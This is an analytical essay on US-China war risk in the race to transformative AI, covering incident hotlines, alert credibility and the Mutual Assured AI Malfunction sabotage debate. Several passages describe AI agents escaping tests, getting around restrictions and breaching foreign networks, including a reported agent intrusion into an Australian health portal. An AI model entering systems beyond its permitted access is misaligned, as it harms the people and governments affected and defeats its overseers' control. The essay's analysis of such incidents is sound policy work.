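# Measures to prevent war during the race to transformative AI

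## Why the risk of war could rise before transformative AI arrives

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The United States and China lead the race to build it, and some strategists fear that before it arrives, one of them might attack the other or mistake an accident for an attack. To reduce this danger, governments and analysts have proposed measures including hotlines, alerts about AI incidents, openness about AI projects and declared limits on attacks against data centres. A few of these measures are partly in place. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC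 News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

### The window

The risk of war could rise in the period when governments expect transformative AI soon but nobody has it yet. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about much else in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but several of them worry about this period. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues there that the uncertain years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most important cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, are more dangerous than its arrival. She compares them to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little of each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to monitor than missiles because much of the progress is in code, datasets and private computing clusters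 that outsiders cannot count.

No one knows how long the window will last, so governments cannot tell when their last chance to act will be. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years off. In the same volume, Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, did not expect it before the 2030s, while the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "potentially unknowable".

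That uncertainty adds to racing pressure, which is the fear that a rival will soon gain a lead too large to recover from, and the haste this fear causes. Racing pressure threatens crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or thinks that the other does. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from growing stronger later, and pre-emptively because it believes the rival is about to strike. Writers on AI often blur the two. Brundage, for example, uses "preemptive war" for an attack to keep a rival from reaching some AI capability, which would usually be called preventive. The difference matters in law as well as in strategy, since a pre-emptive war may be legal, but a preventive one, as Mueller points out, usually is not.

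### The commitment problem

Because war is destructive, rival governments would both do better to reach a bargain than to fight. If both expect one side to win three times in four, for example, they could split the prize roughly 75 to 25 and avoid the losses of fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why sensible leaders may still fail to find such a bargain. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state about to become stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later.

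Suppose that state A is weaker than state B today but will be stronger next year. A promises to leave B alone, but B knows that A will have little reason to keep the promise next year and that no court or police force stands above states to enforce it. In Fearon's model, the most A can do is give up everything in dispute today. If B's coming decline is large enough compared with its cost of war, even that will not stop B from attacking while it still can. B attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once A is strong, even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen when neither state is wicked, both agree exactly on who is stronger, and each understands the other's motives perfectly.

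Fearon uses the example of 1914, when German leaders saw Russian military power growing and feared what Russia would later demand in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth making. In his account, this fear made German leaders more willing to run a serious risk of war, and other causes also contributed. The example therefore does not support expecting racing pressure alone to start a war over AI.

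*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, carries the argument over to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A country that got there first might outgrow the rest of the world, invent weapons that nobody could answer, or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. No outside power could then punish it for breaking a treaty, so a treaty that it signed beforehand would reassure nobody. The essay puts the chance of such an advantage above 50 per cent for a country that develops superintelligence alone. This is a personal estimate, and a great deal hangs on it, because the temptation to attack in Fearon's model grows with the size of the expected shift in power. (Fearon himself has since argued that AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence.)

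The theory also suggests a way to avoid war. A rising state may want to give away or limit some of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. European powers once had a similar practice called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make gains too. A state that is pulling ahead in AI could do something similar by sharing its AI systems or the wealth they produce.

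### Two routes to war

The first route to war is a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI project. The obvious targets are the data centres, chip plants, power supply and networks on which advanced AI depends. Mueller adds the models themselves and the people who build them, and lists missiles, cyberattack, sabotage and assassination as possible means. He considers preventive attack the path to war most closely tied to the race. Leaders would first need a motive, and would then have to decide that force is a good way to act on it. China might never take that second step. Mueller suggests it could let American firms reach AGI first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use, in which case wrecking American laboratories would be self-defeating. The leader in the race may also be tempted to attack if it wants to keep its advantage.

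The second route to war is a mistake rather than a deliberate attempt to stop a rival. Because of a fault in its instructions, an AI agent might stray into the network of a foreign power company or air-defence command. The victim would see an intruder in a system that an enemy would want to disable just before a strike. If its leaders also think that whoever moves first will gain an advantage, they may launch a pre-emptive attack even though no attack was coming. Real technology outages could be misread in a similar way. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) lists outages in the United States among the problems President Donald Trump faced going into his November meeting with Xi. The US government said that it had no evidence of a cyberattack, but if relations had been worse, fewer people might have waited for that statement before reacting.

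Mueller is sceptical of accidental war and says there is strong historical evidence that somebody always decides to start a war. But in the scenario above, a leader does decide, based on a false belief caused by an accident. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can understand or stop them. No leader would decide to start such a war, so the historical record is less reassuring here. Brundage adds that hotlines may be too slow unless governments prepare them for this in advance.

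Fearon compares a crisis of this sort to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peace is self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first is too large. This happens when a side's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. He doubts that leaders have reasoned in such extreme terms, even in July 1914. Where neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to, he thinks communication should easily solve the problem. This is the theoretical case for a hotline, and it fits the second route far better than the first.

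The routes to war are connected. Powell (2006), replying to Fearon, found the same basic mechanism behind preventive war and pre-emptive attack. In practice, a government that already suspects its rival of planning sabotage will interpret an unexplained fire at a data centre as sabotage.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

A rough inequality helps to sort the measures that bear on deliberate attack. A state gains by attacking if

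**s × q × L > C**

Here q is the probability the state assigns to its rival winning the race if it does not attack. L is the loss the state would suffer if the rival won, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose s = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 20; these numbers are illustrative, not estimates. At q = 0.5, qsL is 15, which is less than C, so the state holds back. At q = 0.9, qsL is 27, so it attacks. The threshold is about q = 0.67. The state can therefore go from holding back to attacking just because it has become surer that it is losing, even if the rival's weapons and intentions have not changed.

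The table starts from the dangerous case, q = 0.9, and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

| Measure | Illustrative change | s × q × L | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27 | 20 | Attacks |
| Resilience, such as spare sites and hardened data centres | s falls to 0.2 | 18 | 20 | Holds back |
| Threats of retaliation, or pledges not to attack | C rises to 30 | 27 | 30 | Holds back |
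| Shared benefits | L falls to 70 | 18.9 | 20 | Holds back |
| Transparency that shows the race is still open | q falls to 0.5 | 15 | 20 | Holds back |
| The same transparency, but it also shows where to aim | q falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.5 | 25 | 20 | Attacks |

The effect of transparency is less clear, because it can also raise q, if the rival reveals a larger lead than anyone had suspected, or lower s, if the rival reveals a network too spread out to destroy. The LessWrong essay similarly concludes that shared knowledge of AI capabilities probably makes war less likely, but that a country that learns more about its adversary's progress could become more worried.

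The commitment problem also affects L. A promise to share the gains of AI later lowers L only to the extent that the other side believes it, and a winner with an overwhelming advantage could break it. Mueller advises making benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that neither side has to rely on a single large benefit at the end. Similarly, a pledge not to attack raises C only if the attacker would lose something by breaking it, such as trade or allies.

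Mueller observes that defences deter poorly when an attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying, however small the chance of success. Suppose that a deniable cyber intrusion has C = 1 and s = 0.02. With L = 100 and q = 0.9, the left side is 1.8, which exceeds C, so the intrusion is worth attempting. Quiet sabotage can therefore be worthwhile even when a missile strike is not, and if the sabotage is discovered, it can set off the larger conflict that both governments had avoided.

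The inequality simplifies the decision by treating a government as a single calculating actor with no special aversion to large risks. It also assumes that an attack either prevents the loss or achieves nothing, though real sabotage might only delay the loss. Desperate leaders may also estimate C badly. Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative looked worse.

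Hotlines and human control over weapons do little to change this calculation, because a government that has deliberately decided to stop its rival's AI project has no misunderstanding to clear up. These measures help mainly with the second route, in which leaders must judge whether an attack is already under way. A hotline lets them ask before they act, and keeping a human in charge of the weapons gives them time to hear the answer.

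### Where the race stands in late 2026

The United States is ahead in AI, but estimates of its lead vary. Dan Wang's article *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 12 November) puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity and a gap in capacity that is still widening. Two weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, as Chinese laboratories contend with chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. But in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. These accounts can both be right, since one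 measures time and the other performance. Still, an official in Beijing would have less reason to despair if they believed the Chinese figure rather than the American estimates.

q is a belief, and beliefs about the race have also changed quickly. In April the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That same month, CAISI found a third Chinese model still behind the US frontier. In September the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted an expert who called the gap "narrow and fragile". If one product launch can shift opinion this far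 while most people still think the race is open, a similar surprise near the end could push a government past its tipping point within days.

An attack looks less likely to succeed than the word "race" suggests. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three leading ones in the United States. Mueller similarly argues that the American side is already hard to cripple because of its size and variety.

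Diplomacy has made some progress. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

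### The main views on keeping the peace

Some people, including Kelly, Mishra and Murphy in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), would start by getting Washington and Beijing used to discussing AI risks before an emergency forces them to. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want each power to threaten to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance, to deter both from making one. Others want states to promise not to attack AI infrastructure, and to build it to survive if someone breaks the promise. Those who rely on nuclear deterrence think existing arsenals already deter a serious attack and will continue to after AGI arrives. Another group sees the speed of the race as the source of the danger and wants the competitors to agree on common restraints.

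## The case for communication channels first

The case for starting with communication channels is that they require very little of governments that distrust each other. A channel is a confidence-building measure, an often voluntary step that reduces fear of attack without limiting weapons. Washington and Beijing could open one without agreeing on who is ahead in AI, slowing development or letting inspectors into data centres, as long as both want to avoid a war over a software fault. Sending a warning also reveals little. To report that an AI agent had escaped from a test, the American government would have to describe where the agent went and when, but not how the laboratory trained it or how capable the next model will be.

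Governments that refuse stronger measures may still accept a communication channel. At the White House in September, Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in November that their purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also avoided the hardest dispute, export controls on chips. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the alert proposal Bessent presented to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September left them out. The two leaders reached a deal five days after that meeting.

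It is hard to think of another measure in this field that rivals could agree on in five days. The speed is only partly a good sign, because the deal left nearly every practical detail open.

Supporters such as Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, also want to start early so that officials get practice. The two governments' talks on military uses of AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, suggest why. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch.

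The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised way to manage AI risk. Beijing may still see it that way. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presents AI talks with Washington as part of building "strategic stability" between the countries. Officials are unlikely to resolve such differences during an emergency if they have not done so beforehand.

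The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system that would help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Resilience matters more for AI incidents than for most others, because a runaway agent or a cyberattack could disable the networks that an ordinary hotline depends on. A global system could also reach countries that a hotline between Washington and Beijing leaves out.

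### What the two governments agreed in September

*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that the September talks were the first between the US and Chinese governments devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. As Xi's visit ended on 25 September, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced one late that night.

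The American terms appear in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, which IANS quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese terms appear in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both texts provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident.

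The American and Chinese texts differ in places. In the American text, the two countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agree to establish it, and the next exchange is "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text.

The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese list of understandings doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. A few days later, Trump signed an order replacing "AI" with the new term, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), so both names refer to the same technology. The difference could still cause confusion on a line meant to prevent misunderstandings. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond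 human ability, so a Chinese duty officer who received notice of an "SI incident" might imagine something much worse than a stray software agent.

The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This promise has no deadline and is outside the eight numbered items, in a final sentence that also covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. ABC News also attributed the memorandum to the Chinese statement. In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing interpreted the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally.

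The memorandum and the AI incident channel are separate, but one incident could easily concern both. If an AI agent strayed into an air-defence network, the Chinese military might ask the Pentagon for an explanation while American civilian officials were sending a warning through the AI incident channel. The two American offices would need to give the same account, but the September terms do not link them.

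### Whether the line is running

The next exchange was due in November, when Trump would be in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still in development.

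Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for the relationship. Xinhua did not mention a session of the AI dialogue, the incident channel or the military memorandum. Bessent later discussed the trip in a television interview. AsiaOne's report of the interview covers the leaders' agreement on human involvement in military decisions but does not mention the incident channel. Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen, and the three reached agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic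 meeting in China* (2026).

It is unclear from these accounts whether the November exchange took place or whether the line is working. Officials may have met quietly, and governments can connect a line without announcing it. Still, both leaders could easily have claimed progress on what they had agreed two months earlier, and there is no such claim in the public accounts. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

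Events in Shenzhen gave some support to the view that communication channels can survive rivalry. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions the same week, and a spying scandal had just forced out the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Xi still asked for more communication on AI safety, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. Neither man had to give up anything to say this, so their statements are only weak evidence.

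### What an incident channel needs

A working channel needs a threshold for reporting, staff on duty, a way to authenticate messages, an agreed message format and a rule for what the receiver does. The governments have roughly described the threshold but have said very little about the other requirements.

Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. In September he named runaway agents as one of the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning.

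How an event would look to the other side is a better test of whether to give a warning than the damage done, because an agent can frighten a foreign government without breaking anything. An agent's unauthorised entry into a foreign government, military or power network could require a warning even if it did no harm. Bessent's phrase about each side's own models also does not settle how to treat open-weight models. Anyone can download and run one, so an agent built on a Chinese model might be running on a criminal's computer in a third country. Brookings lists the approach to open-source models among the matters the dialogue still has to settle.

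If engineers in Washington notice a fault at three on a winter afternoon, their message reaches Beijing at four in the morning. A staff member there must be awake to read it and have the authority to wake others. That person also needs contacts in the armed forces and among technical experts, so the mismatch in Geneva is a practical problem. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel.

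The duty desk also depends on others reporting incidents to it. In the United States, private companies run the leading models, and the government cannot warn Beijing about an escape it has not heard of. The country sending the warning therefore needs a second, domestic threshold at which companies must report to the desk within hours.

**Authentication.** The receiver must know that a message really comes from the other government, and not from a hacker or the runaway agent. Digital signatures can prove this. The two governments exchange public keys in advance, the sender signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with the sender's public key. The secret key should stay on equipment that no AI agent can reach. As a second check, the receiver could call back on a separate line. The September provisions on the channel do not mention authentication. Even a valid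 signature would prove only who sent the message, not that its contents are true.

**Form of message.** Berkowitz also found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. A fixed form in both languages would save time and reduce mistranslation. It could cover when the incident began, which systems the agent entered, which network addresses it used, what task it had, whether it is still running and whom to call. None of this exposes a model's weights or training methods. The form could also include how the agent got in, but that could reveal a software flaw that the sender's intelligence services would rather keep secret. The simple case for channels therefore understates how much an alert can reveal, though the sender could leave that item blank at first.

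An alert achieves little if the receiver is free to treat it as a confession and retaliate. At a minimum, the receiver should acknowledge the alert within minutes, preserve its records and report what it finds. It is harder to promise not to counterattack for a set period while investigators check the facts. An attacker could exploit that promise by sending a false alert to buy time. The promise should therefore delay only retaliation, and let the receiver cut off the intruder and protect its systems at once. As of 17 November, the governments had not made public what happens after an alert.

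### An AI agent in a foreign government's system

An incident close to the kind these rules are meant for has already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The new channel would not have carried a warning, because Australia is not on it. A threshold based on damage might also have excluded the incident.

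Suppose that the same thing happened to a Chinese health insurance portal. An agent that a US laboratory is testing gets around a restriction and enters the portal. Engineers notice, shut the agent down and call the American duty desk. The desk sends its counterpart in Beijing a signed message with the times, network addresses and accounts that the agent used. The Beijing desk checks the signature, acknowledges the message and alerts the portal's operators.

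With a prompt alert, Chinese investigators would know whose agent it was and where to look, which could otherwise take weeks to work out. They could compare the addresses and times in the alert with their own records, see which files the agent opened and confirm that its activity stopped when the Americans said it did. If all this matched, they would have some reason to believe the rest of the message.

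They would still have to take the most important points on trust, because a spy who had just been caught might send the same message. They could not tell from their records whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, whether the laboratory was working for an intelligence agency, whether the Americans had deleted any copied data, or whether a second agent was in another network.

Suppose that Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate operation at 30 per cent before they receive any alert, and expect Washington to report 90 per cent of real accidents promptly. How much an alert should change their estimate depends on how often they think a deliberate attacker would send a false one as cover. The illustrative figures below follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

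| Chance that an attacker would send a false alert | Suspicion after an alert | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

The alert almost removes the suspicion in the top row but has no effect in the bottom row, because there attackers and honest governments would behave the same way.

The right-hand column shows a drawback of channels. Once officials expect accidents to produce alerts, they start to treat silence as a sign of guilt. Suppose American companies are slow to tell their own government, so that only 20 per cent of real accidents lead to a prompt alert. In the top row, silence should then raise suspicion only from 30 to 33 per cent, but Chinese officials who still believed the 90 per cent figure would raise it to 79. If Beijing expected prompt alerts and an American company took three months to report an intrusion, as long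 as Australia had to wait, the channel could make an accident look more like an attack than it would have with no channel at all. The domestic duty to report therefore matters as much as the channel, and each government should tell the other honestly what share of accidents it expects to miss.

Racing pressure makes alerts less convincing. Suppose Chinese officials think the race is nearly over and begin with a 60 per cent suspicion of an attack instead of 30 per cent. If they think an attacker would send a false alert half the time, a genuine American alert lowers their suspicion to 45 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in calmer times. If years of truthful alerts had persuaded them that an attacker would send a false one only 10 per cent of the time, the same alert would lower their suspicion from 60 to 14 per cent.

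This is the best reason to open the channel now and use it for minor incidents, since neither side can build such a record during a crisis. But the record would be weaker evidence than the last figure suggests, because a government planning one important deception could still report every earlier small accident honestly.

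## The case for deterring a breakaway with threats of sabotage

An honest alert cannot reassure a government whose rival really is about to win the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for that situation. The United States and China would each threaten to disable any AI project that could give the other lasting dominance, in the hope that neither would attempt one. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

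### Why a rival would not sit by

Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence. It may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI could threaten everyone if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that other states would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and act to disable the project.

Promises would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peace. This is the commitment problem again. But even a leader that everyone trusted would be a threat if it might lose control of what it had built, so its allies would have reason to worry too.

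They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. Today's leads are a matter of months, but if automated researchers did ten years' work in one, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think states can stop such a project. The leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government considering a breakaway should therefore expect to lose the project before it finished, and decide not to start.

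The threatened responses range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI infrastructure and finally wider hostilities, with open force as the last resort. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, classes most of these responses as deterrence by denial, which works by making an attempt likely to fail. The wider hostilities are deterrence by punishment, which works by threatening enough harm that an attempt would not be worthwhile even if it succeeded.

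MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that the great powers may end up threatening each other with sabotage by default. If so, the practical question is whether they can make these threats less dangerous.

The prediction depends on what leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will expect to be disempowered if a rival alone gets superintelligence. But Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports agree Chinese experts do not currently see such a moment approaching. That is good for peace today but a problem for MAIM, because the threat of sabotage deters a government only if it expects its rival to care enough to carry it out. *Against racing to AGI*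 (2025) argues that the main players "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work".

### Keeping the threats from starting a war

Left alone, frightened states might sabotage each other without warning or restraint. Supporters of MAIM therefore propose several measures to make states' behaviour more predictable.

The first is a declared escalation ladder, which sets out in advance what kinds of AI activity would provoke which responses. A state that discovered minor sabotage could then recognise it as a low rung on the ladder rather than the start of a war, and would have a chance to stop its project before the next rung.

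Another measure is to build large data centres far from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer civilians, so the victim would be under less pressure to take revenge on a city. But remote sites also reduce C, the harm an attacker expects to suffer by attacking, in the inequality s × q × L > C. This makes an attack on a false alarm more likely, though less deadly.

Transparency is meant to reduce false alarms. If foreign inspectors, or AI systems inspecting on their behalf, could tell a data centre that runs consumer chatbots from one that runs an intelligence recursion, a rival would have less reason to attack the chatbot data centre. Inspections could begin as a supplement to spying and later support a treaty.

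The strangest proposal is that states should not fortify their AI projects too heavily. Its model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Suppose the rival leaves itself open, so that an attack has a 60 per cent chance of working instead of the 30 per cent in the earlier example. By the same inequality, a state would then attack when the rival's chance of winning, q, reached 33 per cent instead of 67. MAIM's supporters are relying on fear of sabotage to keep q below even that lower threshold. If it does not, the vulnerability they recommend makes an attack more tempting.

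### Where to draw the line

The RAND Corporation published its critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), in the same month as the proposal. One objection, as Mazarr restates it, is that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields.

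Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear attack is a single unmistakable event, but a laboratory can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a war. MIRI adds that a new model's abilities are hard to predict, and that developers can extend them considerably after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the intelligence recursion can serve as a red line. If a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation with no human researchers, they say, a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Governments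 could reduce the uncertainty by talking to each other. If that failed, an early, limited act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

The infrastructure example is weaker than it looks, because a country knows when its power grid has gone down, whereas the automation of research happens gradually inside a company. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that its early stages are arguably already visible in the work coding agents do for AI engineers. A laboratory could also keep a few people to approve the machines' plans and claim that its research was not fully autonomous.

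MIRI also worries that this line comes very late. Some people think a recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that better transparency would let states agree on earlier lines. An earlier line would be safer, but it would forbid more of what the companies already do.

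### Seeing what the rival is doing

A red line is useful only if the other side can see when someone crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, makes this objection most fully. An agency that tracked chips and data centres could still miss a better algorithm, which may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had cost far less than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

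A spy agency might miss a breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and report a rush to build superintelligence. Because dangerous projects would be rare, even a good agency would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it watches 50 large projects, one of which is an intelligence recursion, and that it recognises a real recursion 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless projects. It should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about 84 per cent of its alarms would be false. To reduce that share to half, it would have to wrongly flag less than 2 per cent of the harmless projects.

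Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. Mazarr and the other two RAND analysts similarly warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM's inspections and escalation ladders would reduce a fear that MAIM did not create. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models.

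They are right that a frightened government that can't see what its rival is doing is dangerous under any doctrine. But MAIM would also have that government prepare its sabotage in advance and announce that it will act on what it sees, which leaves less room for doubt when an alarm comes in. Inspections are the promised remedy, and *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat of sabotage as leverage for demanding them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage could perhaps provide that information at first, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend. But an intruder who can read enough to judge a rival's progress can often steal the model as well, so the target has a strong reason to shut the intruder out.

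### Whether sabotage would work

The RAND critique doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere, and that developers may come to depend less on large central sites.

Less violent methods also have limits. MIRI notes that developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and the players' assumptions about sabotage would have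 shaped the result.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that today's industry is vulnerable because its buildings are huge and hot, its security is careless and its chip supply is fragile. A company could fix these weaknesses, but only with a lot of time and money that it would rather spend on the race. They also argue that MAIM needs to last only for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify.

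The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Disabling a country's whole AI industry would mean hitting hundreds of sites, while interrupting one intelligence recursion might mean hitting only the few that run it. A temporary interruption can be enough. If the leader is eight months ahead, a nine-month delay would let its rival catch up, provided the leader does not respond in kind. If it does, both lose nine months and the leader keeps its eight-month lead.

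*Against racing to AGI* argues that the delay itself would be valuable because it would give researchers more time to make AI safe. But algorithms and chips would keep improving until an advanced project no longer needed a giant data centre. The threat of sabotage would therefore weaken even if both sides respected it.

A threat of sabotage can also fail if the other side threatens something worse. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most governments today also consider it normal to train a model but outrageous to fire missiles at a data centre.

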